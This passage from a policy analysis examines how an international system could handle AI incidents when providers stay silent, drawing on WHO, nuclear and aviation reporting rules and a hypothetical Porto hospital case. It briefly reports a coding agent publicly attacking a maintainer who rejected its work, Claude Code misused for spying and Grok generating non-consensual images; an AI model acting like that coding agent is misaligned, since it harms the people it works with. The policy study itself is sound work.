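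Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five. These were spying by a Chinese-linked group that used Claude Code, a flood of fake sexual images from Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two incidents produced alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

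They discarded the other three. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India, and a case about Israeli targeting systems fell under the exclusion for military uses. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before the user carried out a school shooting. AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it, so the case failed the first criterion. This result is awkward for a system meant to deal with silent providers, because the case was about a provider's alleged silence.

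Some of the escalations also depended on what providers chose to disclose. Anthropic detected and disrupted the spying, and OpenAI published the figures on users' mental health. If the spies had used a provider that disclosed nothing, officials might not have known that AI was involved. Investigators found the influence campaign through intelligence work, journalism and media audits. Gomez and colleagues note that even complete data-sharing among AI developers would not have revealed it.

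The test is small, and other assessors following the published severity scale might not have escalated the Grok images or the psychological harm. Both scored only level 3 in each category of harm, below the level needed for escalation. Gomez and colleagues escalated them after treating many similar incidents as one, which seems sensible.

### Four faults in the current rules

The exercise also exposed four weaknesses in existing rules, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53:

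- They often wait for confirmed harm. In California, a developer has to report the theft of its weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, although the best time to respond may be before any of these happens.
- They assess incidents one at a time. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, and each might look only moderately serious alone.
- They rely on legal tests that a developer cannot easily apply. The EU counts breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a developer's logs do not show which of the many such obligations a user has broken.
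- They look for a single event when some harm is continuous. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential to disempower users in fewer than one in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but there was no single day on which an incident occurred.

EU financial rules already address the second fault by requiring firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest a method banks use for fraud. A bank measures its normal losses, sets a limit and escalates when losses exceed it. AI developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then publish regular figures and set similar limits.

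This method would work worst with a silent provider, because outsiders would have no baseline for detecting a rise. Combining related incidents is more promising, since a health regulator can compare reports from several hospitals without the provider's help. The regulator would still need to know that the hospitals were using the same model.

### What national authorities could contribute

An international system would get many of its reports from national authorities, and few countries are ready to supply them. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 "middle powers" (including the EU as a whole), which they define as jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding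 law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

The reporting duties mostly use channels that older rules set up for other purposes, and they fall on the companies those rules already covered. A bank might report an AI failure to its financial regulator, for example, while the company that built the model has no duty to report. This leaves out the developer, which holds the logs, but the companies that do report are within regulators' reach. A local bank or hospital still has to answer its own regulator even if a foreign lab ignores all inquiries.

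India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a national incident database to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. This might persuade an Indian software company to admit a mistake early, but it gives much less incentive to a foreign provider that India could not fine anyway.

Cross-border enforcement is weak even in countries with well-developed AI rules. The World Internet Conference compared the preparedness of 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, using public information up to 31 August 2026. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. The conference scored these three activities together, so the number able to enforce a decision against a foreign provider could be lower.

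About two-thirds of the countries compared had stable arrangements for watching for signs of danger. About a quarter had stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises. A government may therefore notice a problem but have no established way to tell neighbouring countries. The comparison covers published arrangements and does not test whether they work in an emergency. Its recommendations include specialist contact points in each country, agreed deadlines for replies and joint exercises, all of which governments could set up before agreeing on a treaty.

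### Disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and plane crashes

Governments have dealt with uncooperative parties in other fields for decades. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require a country to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours and, if it may be an international emergency, to notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. They must report other events that meet at least two of four criteria: the event is serious, it is unusual, it carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, or it carries a significant risk of causing restrictions on travel or trade.

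The WHO can also use reports from anyone, including doctors, journalists and other governments. It asks the country concerned about any credible report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country turns down the WHO's offer to work together and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments. It cannot fine the country or send in investigators without its permission.

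The WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It picked up public reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, asked China about them the next day and received information on 3 January. The answer came late and left much unknown, but the WHO had been able to ask without waiting for China to notify it.

The nuclear system gives outsiders a smaller formal role. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to promptly tell states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if a release of radioactive material could cross a border and endanger people there. Governments adopted the convention in 1986, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident.

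Radiation monitors still reveal accidents that nobody reports. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments for information, and none acknowledged a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility. The measurements showed that a release had happened and roughly where, but the operator's records of the cause remained unavailable.

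AI incidents sometimes leave traces that the affected organization can detect. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents on its own systems before it knew who had sent them. But no alarm goes off when a language model leaves a dose out of a letter, and two hospitals with the same problem may not know they share it.

Air accident investigators rely on evidence at the scene. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the plane was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative to take part. The investigation aims to prevent another accident and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings, so a pilot or manufacturer has less reason to hide a mistake, although a victim's family can still sue.

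This approach works less well when the country leading the investigation is responsible for the incident. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, denied it for three days, and did not have the flight recorders read until July, in France. The rules gave other countries a right to take part in the investigation, but those countries could not make Iran hand over the recorders sooner.

A hospital that runs a downloaded AI model already has the equivalent of a plane's flight recorder data, but if the model is hosted, the provider has that data. Investigators can also promise not to blame the provider, but a provider that doesn't expect to be punished gains little from that promise.

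When a party refuses to cooperate, these systems can still use evidence that it does not control. Other people can report the event, foreign monitors can detect it, and investigators can study what is left at the scene. The WHO also sets a deadline and has a way to warn other countries when it passes. The parts most likely to fail are those that need the party's own records, such as finding the cause and counting everyone affected.

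### The hospital in Porto under the WHO model

Suppose governments adapted the WHO's reporting rules to AI and set up an international body to receive reports. A hospital in Porto uses a Portuguese software company's version of an open-weight model from Hangzhou, and the lab that published the weights does not answer emails about missing doses. A hospital in Lyon uses a different product based on the same weights.

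The hospital in Porto would report the incident to the Portuguese authorities, who would have 48 hours to assess it. The incident is serious because a patient has died, and it could spread because the same model is in use abroad. Portugal would then have another 24 hours to notify the international body. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the two corrected letters would probably justify at least an alert, because they are near misses that reveal a fault in a model used in several countries.

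The body would then look for similar cases. A doctor in Lyon might already have complained about missing doses, and under the WHO's approach the body could use that complaint even if the French authorities had not reported it. With cases in two countries and two products, it would have good reason to suspect the original AI model.

Under the health rules, the WHO sends its questions to the country where an outbreak is happening. Here that would be Portugal or France, and neither has the lab's records. An AI version of the rules would also have to require a request to the provider's home government, in this case China's, and give it 24 hours to reply.

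Chinese officials could visit the lab and question its staff. Since the government itself would be answering, the lab could not refuse by citing the Chinese law that restricts giving stored data to foreign courts. Officials might still send only a polite acknowledgement, particularly if nobody in China had been harmed. The body could then warn other governments using the evidence it already had.

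| Fact | Who could supply it while the lab stays silent |
|---|---|
| The letter left out the dose and the patient died | The hospital in Porto |
| Two earlier letters had the same fault | The pharmacist |
| Which model wrote the letters | The software company |
| Whether the fault was in the original weights | Independent testers, by comparing the original with the Portuguese version |
| Whether hospitals elsewhere have the same problem | Other health regulators, but only for hospitals that know which model they use |
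| Whether the lab already knew about the fault | The lab's staff or Chinese officials who question them |
| Why training produced the fault | Probably only the lab, which has the training data |
| Whether a corrected version works | Independent testers, if the lab or someone else produces one |

Outsiders could therefore find out most of what a hospital needs to know to protect future patients. The French authorities could, within days, tell the hospital in Lyon to check its letters by hand, without waiting to learn why the model failed. The family's lawyers would have more trouble, because a negligence claim could depend on whether the lab already knew about the fault.

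If the hospital in Porto had used the lab's own servers, the lab might have replaced the faulty version before anyone could test it. An international body could reduce this risk by asking the home government, in its first message, to make the lab preserve the old version and its logs.
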